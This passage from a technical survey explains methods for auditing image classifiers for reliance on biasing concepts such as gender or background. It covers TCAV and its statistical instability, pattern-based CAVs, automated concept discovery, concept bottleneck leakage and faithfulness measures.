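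Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs to examine GoogLeNet and Inception V3, another network for everyday categories. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the scores supported an earlier observation that such networks associate ping-pong balls with a particular race. Neither network had gender or race among its classes. These findings are plausible, but they can't establish that TCAV accurately measures reliance on gender or race, because nobody knew how much the networks actually relied on either.

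To test TCAV against a partly known answer, the researchers trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written in each picture. In one training set the caption always matched the picture, and in the others it was wrong with a fixed probability. They estimated whether each network used the picture or the caption by measuring its accuracy with the captions removed. All four networks still classified cabs accurately, so they relied on the picture for that class, and the TCAV score for the picture was also high. On cucumbers, networks trained with noisier captions were more accurate without captions, and their TCAV scores for the picture were higher too.

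That agreement is encouraging, but the concept images were unusually clean. For the caption concept, Kim and colleagues shuffled every pixel outside the caption, so nothing else in the images could contribute to the CAV. Ordinary photographs of women also differ from photographs of men in clothing, pose and setting, and a CAV can encode any of these. One way to check is to sort other images by how closely their activations align with the CAV. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" concept, the top three were pinstripes, presumably because of the suits in the concept images.

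TCAV has also helped to explain known mistakes. Kim and colleagues applied it to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. The network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2, and the TCAV score for grade 1 was high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade. The doctor they consulted said she would want the network to give that sign less weight at grade 1.

### Variation from one run to the next

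Different random comparison images give different CAVs, and so different scores. As Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out, an auditor may obtain 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another, and draw opposite conclusions. They analysed what happens when the concept images stay fixed and the number N of random images grows. For CAVs fitted by logistic regression, a common type of linear classifier, they proved under mild conditions that

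√N (v_N − v_∞) → Normal(0, Σ),

where v_N is the CAV from N random images, v_∞ is the vector it converges to, and Σ is a fixed covariance matrix. The variance of the CAV therefore falls as 1/N, and ten times as many random images reduce it to a tenth. Experiments with images, tables, text and vision-language models agreed.

The TCAV score does not always become more stable when the CAV does. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, which used between 10 and 300 random images, the score's variance stopped falling or hardly fell. They attribute this mainly to photographs whose sensitivity is close to zero. If the true sensitivity is exactly zero, the estimate is as likely to be positive as negative, however small the error becomes. Averaging over many such photographs doesn't solve the problem because they all share one CAV, and a change in it can flip many of their signs at once. If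 30% of the doctor photographs flipped together, the score would jump by 30 points.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random images among several CAVs and averaging the scores, since the variance of an average over s independent runs falls as 1/s. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) dispute this advice in *α-TCAV*. They model a photograph's estimated sensitivity as a normal variable with mean μ and variance σ²/N, where N is now the total number of concept and comparison images. The chance of a positive sign is then Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For a photograph with μ = 0.1σ, a single CAV from 400 images gives the correct, positive sign 98% of the time. If the auditor divides the same images among 16 CAVs, with 25 images each, each CAV gives the correct sign only 69% of the time, and their average is about 0.69. Averaging makes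 the result more repeatable but also moves it towards neutral, so a weak bias is easier to overlook.

Schnoor and colleagues' alternative, α-TCAV, uses all the images for one CAV and replaces each yes-or-no vote with a gradual one. For m photographs of the class, the score is

(1/m) Σ Φ(κ S(xᵢ)/τᵢ),

where τᵢ is the standard deviation of photograph i's sensitivity due to uncertainty in the CAV, and κ controls how sharply the vote changes around zero. With κ = 1, a sensitivity three standard deviations above zero counts as 0.999 of a vote, and one a tenth of a standard deviation above zero counts as 0.54. Ordinary TCAV would count both as 1. Under the normal model, and if positive and negative values were equally plausible beforehand, each vote at κ = 1 is the probability that the photograph's true sensitivity is positive. Setting κ = 1/√(s−1) instead gives the same expected score as averaging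 s runs, with no larger variance.

The researchers tested this on photographs of birds, using ten attributes, ten species and three networks, and recomputed the CAVs 250 times in each setting. Ordinary TCAV varied the most. The version designed to match an average of five runs stayed close to that average and varied less. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the benefit is mainly that a single score is more reliable.

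α-TCAV does not remove the instability entirely. When the true sensitivity is exactly zero and κ = 1, the variance of a photograph's vote falls from 1/4 to 1/12, but adding images doesn't reduce it further. Nor does this version measure the size of the effect. As the CAV becomes more precise, τᵢ shrinks, and even a tiny sensitivity eventually counts as a full vote.

### Pattern-based CAVs

More images reduce random error, but the CAV may still converge to the wrong direction. The linear classifier is trained to separate two sets of activations, and the direction that best separates them can differ from the direction in which the concept changes them. In the constructed two-dimensional example, each photograph of a woman has the activation of a comparison photograph plus (2, 0), so the concept changes only the first entry. But both sets also vary along the diagonal (1, 1) for unrelated reasons.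 The classifier therefore learns the direction (0.71, −0.71), which is perpendicular to that diagonal and 45 degrees away from the concept's effect.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, propose a pattern-based CAV, which reverses the regression. Instead of predicting the concept label from the activations, it predicts each entry of the activation from the concept label. With a yes-or-no concept, the solution is proportional to the difference between two averages:

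v_pattern = (mean activation of concept images) − (mean activation of comparison images).

In the example, this gives (2, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length 1. The sensitivities for the five doctors are then −1, 1, 0.5, 2 and −1, and the TCAV score is 0.6 instead of 0.2. The auditor's conclusion about women would reverse, although the network and the photographs are the same.

Pahde and colleagues tested which kind of CAV is closer to a concept's true direction in real networks, using images in which they could add or remove the concept. They wrote timestamps on skin photographs, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and varied the body parts of artificial birds. The change in activation between the two versions of an image gave the true direction. Pattern-based CAVs were more closely aligned with it than classifier-based ones at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard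 image network, and for all three kinds of image. Classifier-based CAVs were better at separating images with the concept from images without it. High accuracy of the linear classifier is therefore evidence that the layer encodes something about the concept, but not that the CAV points in the true direction.

Pattern-based CAVs also have no settings to tune, and in Wenkmann and Garreau's comparison on tabular data, the difference of means gave the most stable CAV for a given amount of computing time. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) proved that another recent method, FastCAV, always produces a positive multiple of the pattern-based vector. The two methods must therefore give identical TCAV scores, since TCAV counts only signs.

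A difference of means removes variation unrelated to the concept but keeps anything correlated with it in the chosen photographs. If the women in them wear scrubs more often than the men, the average difference includes scrubs. Schnoor and colleagues found a similar problem in their α-TCAV experiment. An attribute such as wing colour is more common in some bird species than in others, so a CAV from photographs pooled across species partly encodes species. Scores from pooled CAVs could differ considerably from scores based on within-species comparisons.

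### Disagreement between layers

The result can depend on which layer the auditor chooses. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a texture such as stripes influenced the zebra score from early layers on, while the association between race and ping-pong balls grew stronger towards the output. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) reports that at some layers even the concepts "dotted" and "zigzagged" score highly for zebras.

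Nicolson and colleagues explain why CAVs from different layers generally can't be equivalent. Let f be the part of the network that turns an earlier layer's activation a into a later one's. Two CAVs, v₁ at the earlier layer and v₂ at the later one, are consistent if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every image.

Networks usually replace negative numbers with zero somewhere between layers. Adding 1 to an entry of −3 then has no effect on later layers, whereas adding 1 to an entry of 2 raises the result by 1, so no single v₂ can match both changes. Scores from different layers can therefore disagree without any of them being wrong, because each describes a different change to the network's computation. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs at several layers. An auditor should also choose the layers beforehand, because anyone who chooses afterwards can pick the layer that gives the most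 convenient result.

If only one linear layer separates the activation from the class scores, the gradient is the same for every photograph, so each CAV gives a score of 0 or 1 (an α-TCAV score can fall between). An average of 0.8 over many runs then means that 80% of the CAVs had a positive sensitivity, not that the concept raises the score for 80% of doctors.

He and colleagues try to remove the disagreement between layers by merging the CAVs from all layers into one. They compress each layer's CAV to a common length, train a small network to move vectors for the same concept closer together, combine these into a single vector, and convert it back into a CAV for each layer. The resulting scores vary less between layers, but the training penalises such variation, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the scores are correct.

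A CAV can also depend on where the concept appears in the concept images. Nicolson and colleagues built an artificial dataset of coloured and textured shapes and showed that concept images with stripes on the left can produce a CAV for "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. Portraits of women with the face always in the centre could cause the same problem in a gender audit.

### The choice of images

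The comparison images help determine what a CAV means, though people usually treat them as an unimportant detail. Nicolson and colleagues found that changing them substantially altered the meaning of CAVs in a network that detects melanoma. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) showed that someone could exploit this dependence. They chose in advance whether to raise or lower the sensitivity for each of three classes, then searched for a CAV that did so. On ResNet-18, two choices of target produced clearly different sets of sensitivities for the same concept. The attack operates on activations, so it is a worst case, and selecting among ordinary photographs might have a smaller effect. Still, a company that chose its own comparison images could influence its own audit, which is a reason for an outside auditor to choose them in advance.

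The choice of concept images matters at least as much. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) computed CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene classifier, once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from Pascal. They compared each concept's two CAVs by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was about 0.08 (the paper gives both 0.078 and 0.087). It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have a similarity near zero, so the two datasets produced almost unrelated vectors for the same concept.

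Each of these CAVs could still recognise its concept fairly well in its own collection, with an average AUC above 0.85. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the CAVs disagree because the collections differ too much in content. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. Part of the disagreement may instead come from the linear classifiers, which can miss the concept's true direction in different ways on different data. The researchers recommend concept images that resemble the network's training data. For the doctor-nurse classifier, that would mean photographs of women and men at work in hospitals, not celebrity portraits.

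Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether networks really use the concepts in such explanations. If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets and bathtubs, those objects should be easier to learn than the class "bathroom". They measured learnability by average precision, which is high when a model ranks images containing a concept above images without it, and adjusted the scores to make rare and common concepts comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, a dataset often used for TCAV, and 37.5% for the scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, "toilet" 39.9% and "bathtub" 11.1%.

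This comparison somewhat favours the classes, because the network was trained to recognise them, while only a linear classifier on fixed features was trained to recognise the concepts. The objection also matters less for attributes that networks learn easily, such as sex in Jones and Glocker's chest X-rays.

Even a correct set of scores is of limited use if it is too long to follow. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to identify concepts in images and then guess which of four scenes a network had predicted, using weighted lists of concepts as explanations. With lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts, people recognised 72%, 61% and 57% of the concepts present, and the median time per image rose from 17 seconds with the shortest list to 46 with the longest. They guessed the prediction correctly about 64% of the time regardless of the list's length, compared with 60% for people who saw only example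 images.

When offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% of participants chose one with 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose the one with 64. The researchers therefore suggest a limit of 32. This limit partly reflects the options offered, since participants could not choose 40 or 50, and they evaluated weighted lists, not TCAV scores. The limit is still far below the 1,197 Broden concepts that some methods use.

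### Scoring a single photograph

TCAV gives one number for a whole class, so it can't show whether gender affected the decision about a particular doctor. Shukla, Bharati and Turk (2023), in *CAVLI*, adapt it to single images by combining it with LIME, a method that hides parts of an image to find out which ones affect a prediction. Their procedure divides the photograph into small regions and makes many copies with random regions hidden. For each copy, it records both the class score and the sensitivity to the concept. Two linear models then estimate how much each region contributes to the decision and how much to the concept. The final score is

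(correlation between the two sets of contributions) × (sensitivity of the whole photograph).

A high value is supposed to mean that the network bases its decision on the same regions that it associates with the concept. This is not enough to show that the concept affects the decision, because a smile detector can rely on the face, which also contains information about gender, without gender affecting its output. Multiplying the correlation by the sensitivity is also a problem because the product is positive when both are negative.

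The published tests don't settle whether the score works. Shukla and colleagues write that "stripes" had the highest average score for zebras in GoogLeNet and ResNet, but in their table "grassland" has a higher average in both (0.26 against 0.17 in GoogLeNet). They also trained a smile detector on CelebA images chosen so that women smiled more often than men. The average score was highest for smiling women, at 0.013, and lowest for smiling men, at 0.004. That order fits the bias in the training data, but the values are tiny and the paper gives no margin of error.

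## Finding biasing concepts that nobody has named

TCAV scores only the concepts that an auditor thinks to test. Suppose most of the doctors in the training photographs stand in front of a bookshelf. An auditor who tests "woman", "white coat" and "stethoscope" might find nothing wrong with a classifier that relies on the bookshelf. Group metrics wouldn't reveal this reliance either, unless someone had labelled which photographs contain a bookshelf.

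Several methods therefore list candidate concepts automatically, using the network's activations or a large vocabulary. They also need a way to decide which candidates are suspicious, since a bird classifier should respond to beaks but not to water.

### Splitting activations into concepts

Vitry and colleagues start with a trained network, whose weights they leave alone, and an audit set with class labels but no group labels. For each class, they take the images that the network assigns to it, cut them into patches, enlarge the patches and record their activations at the last layer before the class scores. All entries at that layer are zero or positive. With n patches and p entries per activation, this gives an n × p matrix A. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) then searches for two smaller matrices without negative entries, U (n × r) and W (p × r), that minimise

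½ ‖A − U Wᵀ‖²,

which is half the sum of the squared differences between A and its reconstruction. Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one patch. If "foliage" is (2, 1, 0) and "feathers" is (0, 0, 1), a patch with activation (4, 2, 1) contains two units of foliage and one of feathers. Concepts can add up but never cancel, so they often correspond to recognisable parts of a picture. The auditor interprets a concept by looking at the patches that contain most of it, which assumes that people can recognise what those patches have in common.

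### The gradient bias score

Vitry and colleagues use the network's mistakes to rank the concepts. For the class "waterbird", a false negative is a waterbird that the network labels "landbird". The bird is in the picture, so the mistake probably happened because the water was missing. A false positive is a landbird that the network labels "waterbird", probably because there is water in the picture. A correction should therefore add the water concept to false negatives and remove it from false positives.

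The correction changes the activation and leaves the weights fixed:

a′ = a − d ∇L(a),

where L is the loss, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability, and d is the step size. The researchers set any negative entries of a′ to zero and compute the concept amounts for a and a′. Let I_k(a) be 1 if the amount of concept k is above zero and 0 otherwise. The bias score for a class is

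S_k = ½ [mean of I_k(a′) − I_k(a) over false negatives + mean of I_k(a) − I_k(a′) over false positives].

Suppose there are 100 false negatives, and the water concept is active in 10 of them before the step and 80 after. Among 50 false positives, it is active in 45 before and 15 after. Its score is ½ (0.70 + 0.60) = 0.65. If a beak concept is active in 80 of the false negatives before the step and 90 after, and in 20 of the false positives before and 10 after, it scores only ½ (0.10 + 0.20) = 0.15. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts that score above 0.55 as biasing.

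The reasoning assumes that the network picks up the bird's features even in a false negative. If reeds hide half of a duck, the missing evidence may be the duck itself, and the step could add a legitimate "bill" concept. The score would then indicate a bias when the example was only hard. An audit set with few errors is also a problem, because the score averages over very few images.

### Backgrounds, hair and gender

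On Waterbirds, the factorization produced a concept dominated by background at every setting the researchers recommend. They used outlines of the birds to measure how much of each concept's strongest patches was background. Concepts with scores above 0.55 averaged more than 80% background. An automatic labelling tool described typical ones with words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds.

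Gender in CelebA was harder to recover. Vitry and colleagues measured how well each concept matched the annotated attribute with the absolute Matthews correlation, which is 0 for unrelated yes-or-no variables and 1 for a perfect match. Among statistically significant pairs, the biasing concepts averaged 0.39 on Waterbirds, against 0.15 for other concepts. On CelebA the averages were 0.16 and 0.12, and no concept exceeded 0.4. The CelebA concepts showed hair, eyes with make-up, lips or dark backgrounds. A small patch can contain long hair or lipstick but not everything that distinguishes photographs of men from photographs of women, so each concept captured only part of the difference. An auditor of the doctor-nurse classifier might similarly find "long hair" and "earrings" and have to infer that both relate to gender.

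To check whether the biasing concepts affect decisions, the researchers subtracted them from each test image's activation, rescaled the result to the activation's original length and let the network classify it. For comparison, they also subtracted the same number of random concepts.

| Worst-group accuracy | Original network | Biasing concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
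| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The gain of 17.9 points on Waterbirds is good evidence that the network used those concepts. The gain of 10.4 points on CelebA is weaker evidence, because the result for random removal has a reported uncertainty of 17.9 points. Retraining with group labels does much better. One such method reaches worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, though the Waterbirds figure comes from a larger network.

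In the third dataset, each handwritten digit usually has its own colour. Removing the biasing concepts reduced performance on the worst-performing group, probably because the concept vectors also encode the digit's shape. To test for false alarms, networks were also trained on digits with random colours. On average, between one and two concepts per network still passed the 0.55 threshold, although none scored above 0.7. An auditor who wants few false alarms should therefore use a higher threshold, although it will miss more biases.

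### Searching a vocabulary

Methods that find biases through a classifier's mistakes fail when the audit set has no images on which the bias causes a mistake. If every doctor in the audit set stands in front of a bookshelf and no nurse does, the classifier makes no errors that would expose its reliance on books. *CUBIC* (Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing phrases instead of images.

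Their method applies to classifiers that consist of a single linear layer on top of a vision-language model such as CLIP. CLIP converts both images and texts into vectors, known as embeddings, in a shared space. Let n be the vector of length 1 perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards class 1. The auditor picks a label L that fits every image, such as "person", and embeds it with and without a concept C, for example "person, blond hair" and "person". If T is the text encoder, the score is

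cos α_C = n · [T(L, C) − T(L)] / ‖T(L, C) − T(L)‖.

A positive score means that adding the concept moves the label's embedding towards class 1, and a negative score means a move towards class 0. The auditor doesn't need images to compute the score, so they can test a huge vocabulary. Méndez and colleagues extracted about 160,000 phrases from a collection of image captions.

Some of the highest-scoring phrases are legitimate evidence, such as "spectacles" for a classifier that detects glasses. The researchers use a language model to identify and remove phrases related to the class. This automates the judgement about which evidence is fair, which could cause mistakes with doctors and nurses. For example, the filter might remove "midwife" because it is related to nursing, even though the word could be a sign of gender bias.

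CUBIC was tested on classifiers trained on thousands of subsets of CelebA, each with a chosen correlation between the class and another attribute. The correct answer was taken to be the attribute that most changed the classifier's accuracy on one class relative to the other. With no list of candidates, CUBIC's top phrase was correct 21% of the time, and one of its top five was correct 37% of the time. B2T, which extracts keywords from captions of misclassified images, scored 4% and 14%. CUBIC did clearly better here, but it still missed the strongest bias in most cases. The two methods were closer on Waterbirds, where B2T's top phrase was correct slightly more often (33% against 29%).

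CUBIC's score is better at comparing classifiers than at judging one alone. Across Waterbirds classifiers with different amounts of background bias, its rank correlation with the measured bias was 0.99. But a score near zero does not reliably mean that a classifier is unbiased. A classifier trained on data without the correlation between bird type and background scored 0.045 for "water background", while one with a measured bias of −11.4, on a scale from −100 to 100, scored −0.002. The test also compares the score with accuracy gaps between groups, so it does not directly establish that CUBIC measures a classifier's reliance on a concept.

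Captions can supply the vocabulary too. Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, study image search, where a vision-language model ranks pictures by how well they match a query and there are no class labels to get wrong. They caption every picture, extract the things each caption mentions, and compute for each thing e

Δ(e) = (share of the top-ranked pictures that mention e) − (share of all pictures that mention e).

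When one model searched a collection of faces for "person", it favoured pictures of Asian women by 18.7 percentage points and smiling faces by 12.3. Of 15 such associations that could be checked in another collection of faces, 14 had the same direction there.

Parent and colleagues prove that a captioning model's own biases need not invalidate the result. If the captioning model mentions e in a share α of the pictures that contain e and a share β of those that don't, the expected measured difference is (α − β) times the true one. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 20 points is measured as 14 on average. The proof assumes that α and β are the same for top-ranked pictures as for the rest. If smiles are easier to caption in close-ups and the model being tested prefers close-ups, it could appear to favour smiling when it doesn't.

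### Comparing the dataset with the model

A concept that is common in a class's training images may or may not affect the trained network. Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, present BAGEL, a tool that compares how often a concept occurs in the data with how often it can be detected inside the network. For concept c and class y, the frequency in the data is

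p_data(c | y) = (images of class y with concept c) / (images of class y).

Where a dataset has no concept labels, the researchers use CLIP to label whether each image contains the concept. For each layer, they train a logistic regression to predict the concept from the activation. The model's frequency, p_model(c | y), is the average probability that this regression predicts over the images of class y. BAGEL draws the results as a graph with lines between classes and concepts. A line is green if both frequencies reach a threshold, normally 0.5, blue if only the data's frequency does, and red if only the model's does. For a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves, "forest", "mountain" and "wood" had red lines, which Chorna and colleagues interpret as biases in the model that are absent from the data.

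That interpretation is doubtful. If the logistic regression were perfect, the two frequencies would be equal whether or not the network used the concept, so a green line shows only that the layer contains information about the concept. The researchers also gave images with and without the concept equal total weight in training, so a regression that has learned nothing predicts about 0.5 for every image. A concept that is rare in the data could therefore get a red line simply because the layer contains no information about it.

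Chorna and colleagues acknowledge that detecting a concept in a network does not establish that the network uses it. Their main test measures how many of the data's five most skewed concepts each method recovers. Results are averaged over eight networks, each at its best layer. One version of BAGEL recovered 88% for huskies and wolves, compared with 60% for TCAV, but TCAV did better for cats and dogs, with 90% compared with 80%. However, the test measures agreement with the data, so a method would lose points for correctly reporting that a network did not use a skewed concept.

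### Sparse autoencoders

With only ten concepts per class, NMF can merge things that an auditor would want to keep separate. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands. It is a small network that converts an activation a into a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then reconstructs a from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc a), â = W_dec z,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|z_j|. The last term penalises the use of many numbers at once, which encourages each one to stand for a single recognisable concept.

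In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) use such concepts to look for bias in datasets. They hide the region of each image where a concept is active, then hide everything except that region, and each time use CLIP to measure how well the image still matches its class. Concepts that matter most for the match count as part of the class, such as a turtle's shell. The rest are context, and a context concept counts as a bias if its average strength in the class is more than one standard deviation above the mean for all context concepts. In the photo dataset ImageNet, about 75% of the leatherback turtles are on beaches. The method also found that pictures of bridegrooms often have an East Asian setting, a skew nobody had annotated.

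On a benchmark with known biases, Choi and Lim retrieved ten images for each biasing concept and counted how many contained the right attribute. On Waterbirds and CelebA, all of them did, as was also true for two earlier methods. On the harder NICO++ dataset, 73% to 74% did, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. Across ImageNet and the other real-world datasets they examined, they found an average of 2.45 biasing concepts per class, but this average is weak evidence of how biased those datasets are. The threshold for counting a concept as biasing is relative to the other context concepts in the same class, so some concepts would probably exceed it even in a carefully balanced dataset.

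ConceptScope describes the data, but a network trained on photos of turtles on beaches might still rely on the shell rather than the beach. To measure a concept's effect on a classifier, one can change the concept's strength in the activation and observe the output. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this for a classifier that predicts gender from CLIP embeddings of CelebA faces. Strengthening "bearded" or "glasses" moved the score towards male, and strengthening "blonde" moved it towards female. The effects levelled off as the strength increased, so a slope measured at one point, as in TCAV, would not have predicted the full change.

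Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, apply a similar test to many concepts at once. They use cross-layer transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders that predicts what later layers compute instead of reconstructing one layer's activation. The transcoder's weights indicate how strongly each concept feeds into others. For 50 ImageNet classes, they set the ten most strongly connected concepts to their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, whereas doing the same to random concepts did not reduce it. The accuracy of another network, DINO, fell less, from 76% to 62%. These concepts matter to the predictions, but the test does not show which are spurious and which are legitimate.

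### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

Instead of searching a finished network for concepts, a developer can build one that must decide by them. A concept bottleneck model first gives the image a score c_j for each of M named concepts and then computes the score of class k as a weighted sum:

s_k = b_k + Σ_j w_kj c_j.

The product w_kj c_j is concept j's contribution to the decision. An auditor can read the weights directly. If "woman" is not among the concepts, gender seems unable to affect the decision.

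Gender information can still reach the final layer through leakage, where a concept score carries information that its name doesn't suggest. Suppose the score for "a stove" averages a fifth of a standard deviation higher in photographs of women. Someone who guessed gender from that score alone would be right only 54% of the time. But with 100 such concepts that vary independently, the differences combine to two standard deviations, enough to guess correctly 84% of the time. The final layer can learn to use this combination even though no single weight looks suspicious.

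Tong and colleagues studied leakage in a bottleneck model that classifies the activities in imSitu. GPT-3 generated the concepts, such as "a kettle" and "a beach", and CLIP scored how well each of the 1,976 concepts left after the first filters matched an image. For one photograph of someone frying food, 332 concepts contributed to the prediction. The largest contributions came from "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven", which are relevant to frying. However, the smallest 307 contributions added up to about as much as the top eight, and removing those 307 changed the prediction to "cooking". An explanation that listed only the top 25 concepts would therefore have omitted contributions that the prediction depended on.

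The bottleneck removed little gender information. Bias amplification, again based on guessing gender from the predictions, was 8.19 points with the bottleneck and 8.68 for the network trained on CLIP features without one. Accuracy fell from 44.1% without the bottleneck to 41.5% with it.

To find suspicious concepts, the researchers trained the model to predict gender and looked at which concepts had the largest weights. Some were obvious signs of gender, such as "a necktie" and "a blouse", but others were less obvious, such as "clay", "a mat" and "a goal". Deleting the most biased concepts and retraining did not reduce bias amplification, presumably because the model learned to extract gender from the remaining ones. Setting the concepts to zero without retraining reduced it by 0.3 to 0.5 points, but also lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

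Limiting the number of concepts per image helped more. A model that keeps only the highest concept scores and sets the others to zero reduced amplification to 7.84 points, with 43.4% accuracy. Tong and colleagues then added adversarial training, in which a second network learns to predict gender from the model's output and the model learns to prevent it. This reduced amplification to 6.29 points, with 42.7% accuracy, but it requires gender labels. Some leakage remains even then, so a weight of zero on every gendered concept is poor evidence that a bottleneck model does not use gender.

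### Are discovered concepts faithful to the model?

An explanation can look convincing and still misrepresent how the network reaches its output. Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, presented at the CVPR computer-vision conference in 2026, test this by trying to reproduce the output from the explanation alone. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), takes the amount u_ik of each discovered concept k for class i and the importance α_ik that the discovery method gives it, and predicts the class score as

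ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik u_ik.

They convert the predicted scores into probabilities p̂_i and compare these with the network's own probabilities p_i. The error for an image is ½ Σ |p_i − p̂_i|, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities match and 1 when they don't overlap. A second measure averages the errors in the raw scores. The predicted scores are deliberately simple sums, because a person reading a list of concepts and importances can't do much more than add them up.

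Since nobody knows how faithful a real explanation is, Kumar and Ahuja tested their measure, SURF, on three explanations whose order of quality they knew. The best used the network's own final weights as its concepts and importances. The second kept those concepts but had random importances, and the worst had random concepts too. Their SURF errors were 0, 0.86 and 0.88, in the expected order. An older measure, from the ICE discovery method, ignores importances, so it gave a perfect result even when they were random. Another older measure, from the C-SHAP method, trains an extra network with a million parameters to reconstruct the activation. One version matched the classifier's top class 98% of the time with random concepts and 9% of the time with the network's own weights. SURF was certain to give the best explanation a perfect result, because that explanation has the same form as the sum.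 The test is still useful because the older measures failed it.

The researchers then tested seven discovery methods, with five concepts per class, on a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures into the classes of Caltech-101, a collection of object photographs.

| Discovery method | SURF error in probabilities | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
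| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| C-SHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

CRAFT's explanations usually point to the right class but give very different probabilities from the network's. For CRAFT and three of the other methods, allowing more concepts improved the results little or made them worse. Sparse autoencoders did best on this task, but when a network classified 40 facial attributes in CelebA, their explanations matched its answers only 82% of the time, compared with 97% for MCD.

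Vitry and colleagues take their factorization from CRAFT. Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the error to concepts that a method learns from images of one class and then applies to images of others. The gradient bias score likewise learns the concepts for "waterbird" from images that the network labels "waterbird", then applies them to false negatives, which the network labels something else. The measured amounts of water and feathers in the false negatives may therefore be inaccurate.

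A list of concepts could have poor overall faithfulness, reproducing the class probabilities badly, and still include a real concept such as the water behind the birds in Waterbirds. The gain in worst-group accuracy on that dataset is independent evidence for that concept. Kumar and Ahuja object to tests that delete concepts, because setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly and can produce activations that no real image would cause. Their objection applies more to claims about how the network normally works than to an improvement in accuracy on real test images.

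## Separating reliance from correlation in the audit data

A layer of the doctor-nurse classifier can contain information about gender that the classifier never uses. People usually look for such information with a linear probe, a linear model that predicts a concept from the layer's activations, such as BAGEL's logistic regressions. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that it is a mistake to treat a probe's accuracy as a measure of how important the concept is to the network, as researchers often do. If most of the doctors in the audit set are men, any layer that separates doctors from nurses will also partly separate men from women, even if the network classifies by clothing alone. In the language-model research that the paper reviews, removing a property that a probe could detect often left the model's predictions unchanged.

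Concepts can also be correlated with each other. In CelebA, beards and neckties appear almost only in photographs of men, so the CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" point in nearly the same direction. When researchers moved a generative model's activations towards "necktie", the generated faces also gained moustaches.

Two methods are meant to remove such correlations statistically, without editing images. One tests whether the output still depends on an attribute among images with the same true label. The other divides a layer's variance among many concepts at once.

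### Dependence given the true label

The test comes from *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler), which describes supervised learning as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The true label affects both the features that appear in an image and the training set, which determines the network's weights. The network combines these weights with features of a new image to produce a prediction P. An auditor wants to know whether there is an arrow from a particular feature X to P.

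A correlation between X and P is not enough, because the label affects both. Reimers and colleagues use Reichenbach's common cause principle, which holds that if two variables are dependent, either one causes the other or a third variable causes both. The prediction can't cause the feature, since the network computes it afterwards. In their graph, the only possible common cause is the label Y. They therefore test the null hypothesis

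P is independent of X, given Y.

If the test rejects it, they conclude that the network uses X.

They demonstrated this on noisy pictures of a box or a cross. Their network had a single filter of six pixels, so it could detect only one small pattern, which they could identify from its weights. Seven such patterns occur in every box and in no cross. All seven predicted the network's output almost perfectly, with squared correlations between 0.978 and 1.000. Once they held the label fixed, only the pattern that matched the filter was still significantly correlated with the output. The p-values for the other six were between 0.38 and 0.98.

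Plain dependence can be misleading even for an ideal classifier, as Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Coditional Adversarial Debiasing*, proved for the linear case. Let S be the legitimate signal, such as clothing, and let the label be Y = ζS. The unwanted feature is B = αS + βN, where N is independent of S. An ideal classifier outputs the correct label, so P = ζS and

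Cov(P, B) = ζα Var(S).

The dependence between P and B is not zero if the unwanted feature correlates with the signal. The parity gap of the perfect doctor-nurse classifier described earlier is an example. Given the label, however, P doesn't vary, so it can't depend on B. The proof assumes that the unwanted attribute has no effect on the label. This assumption fails for a system that predicts absence from work, because pregnancy links sex to the number of days absent.

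### What the test can and can't distinguish

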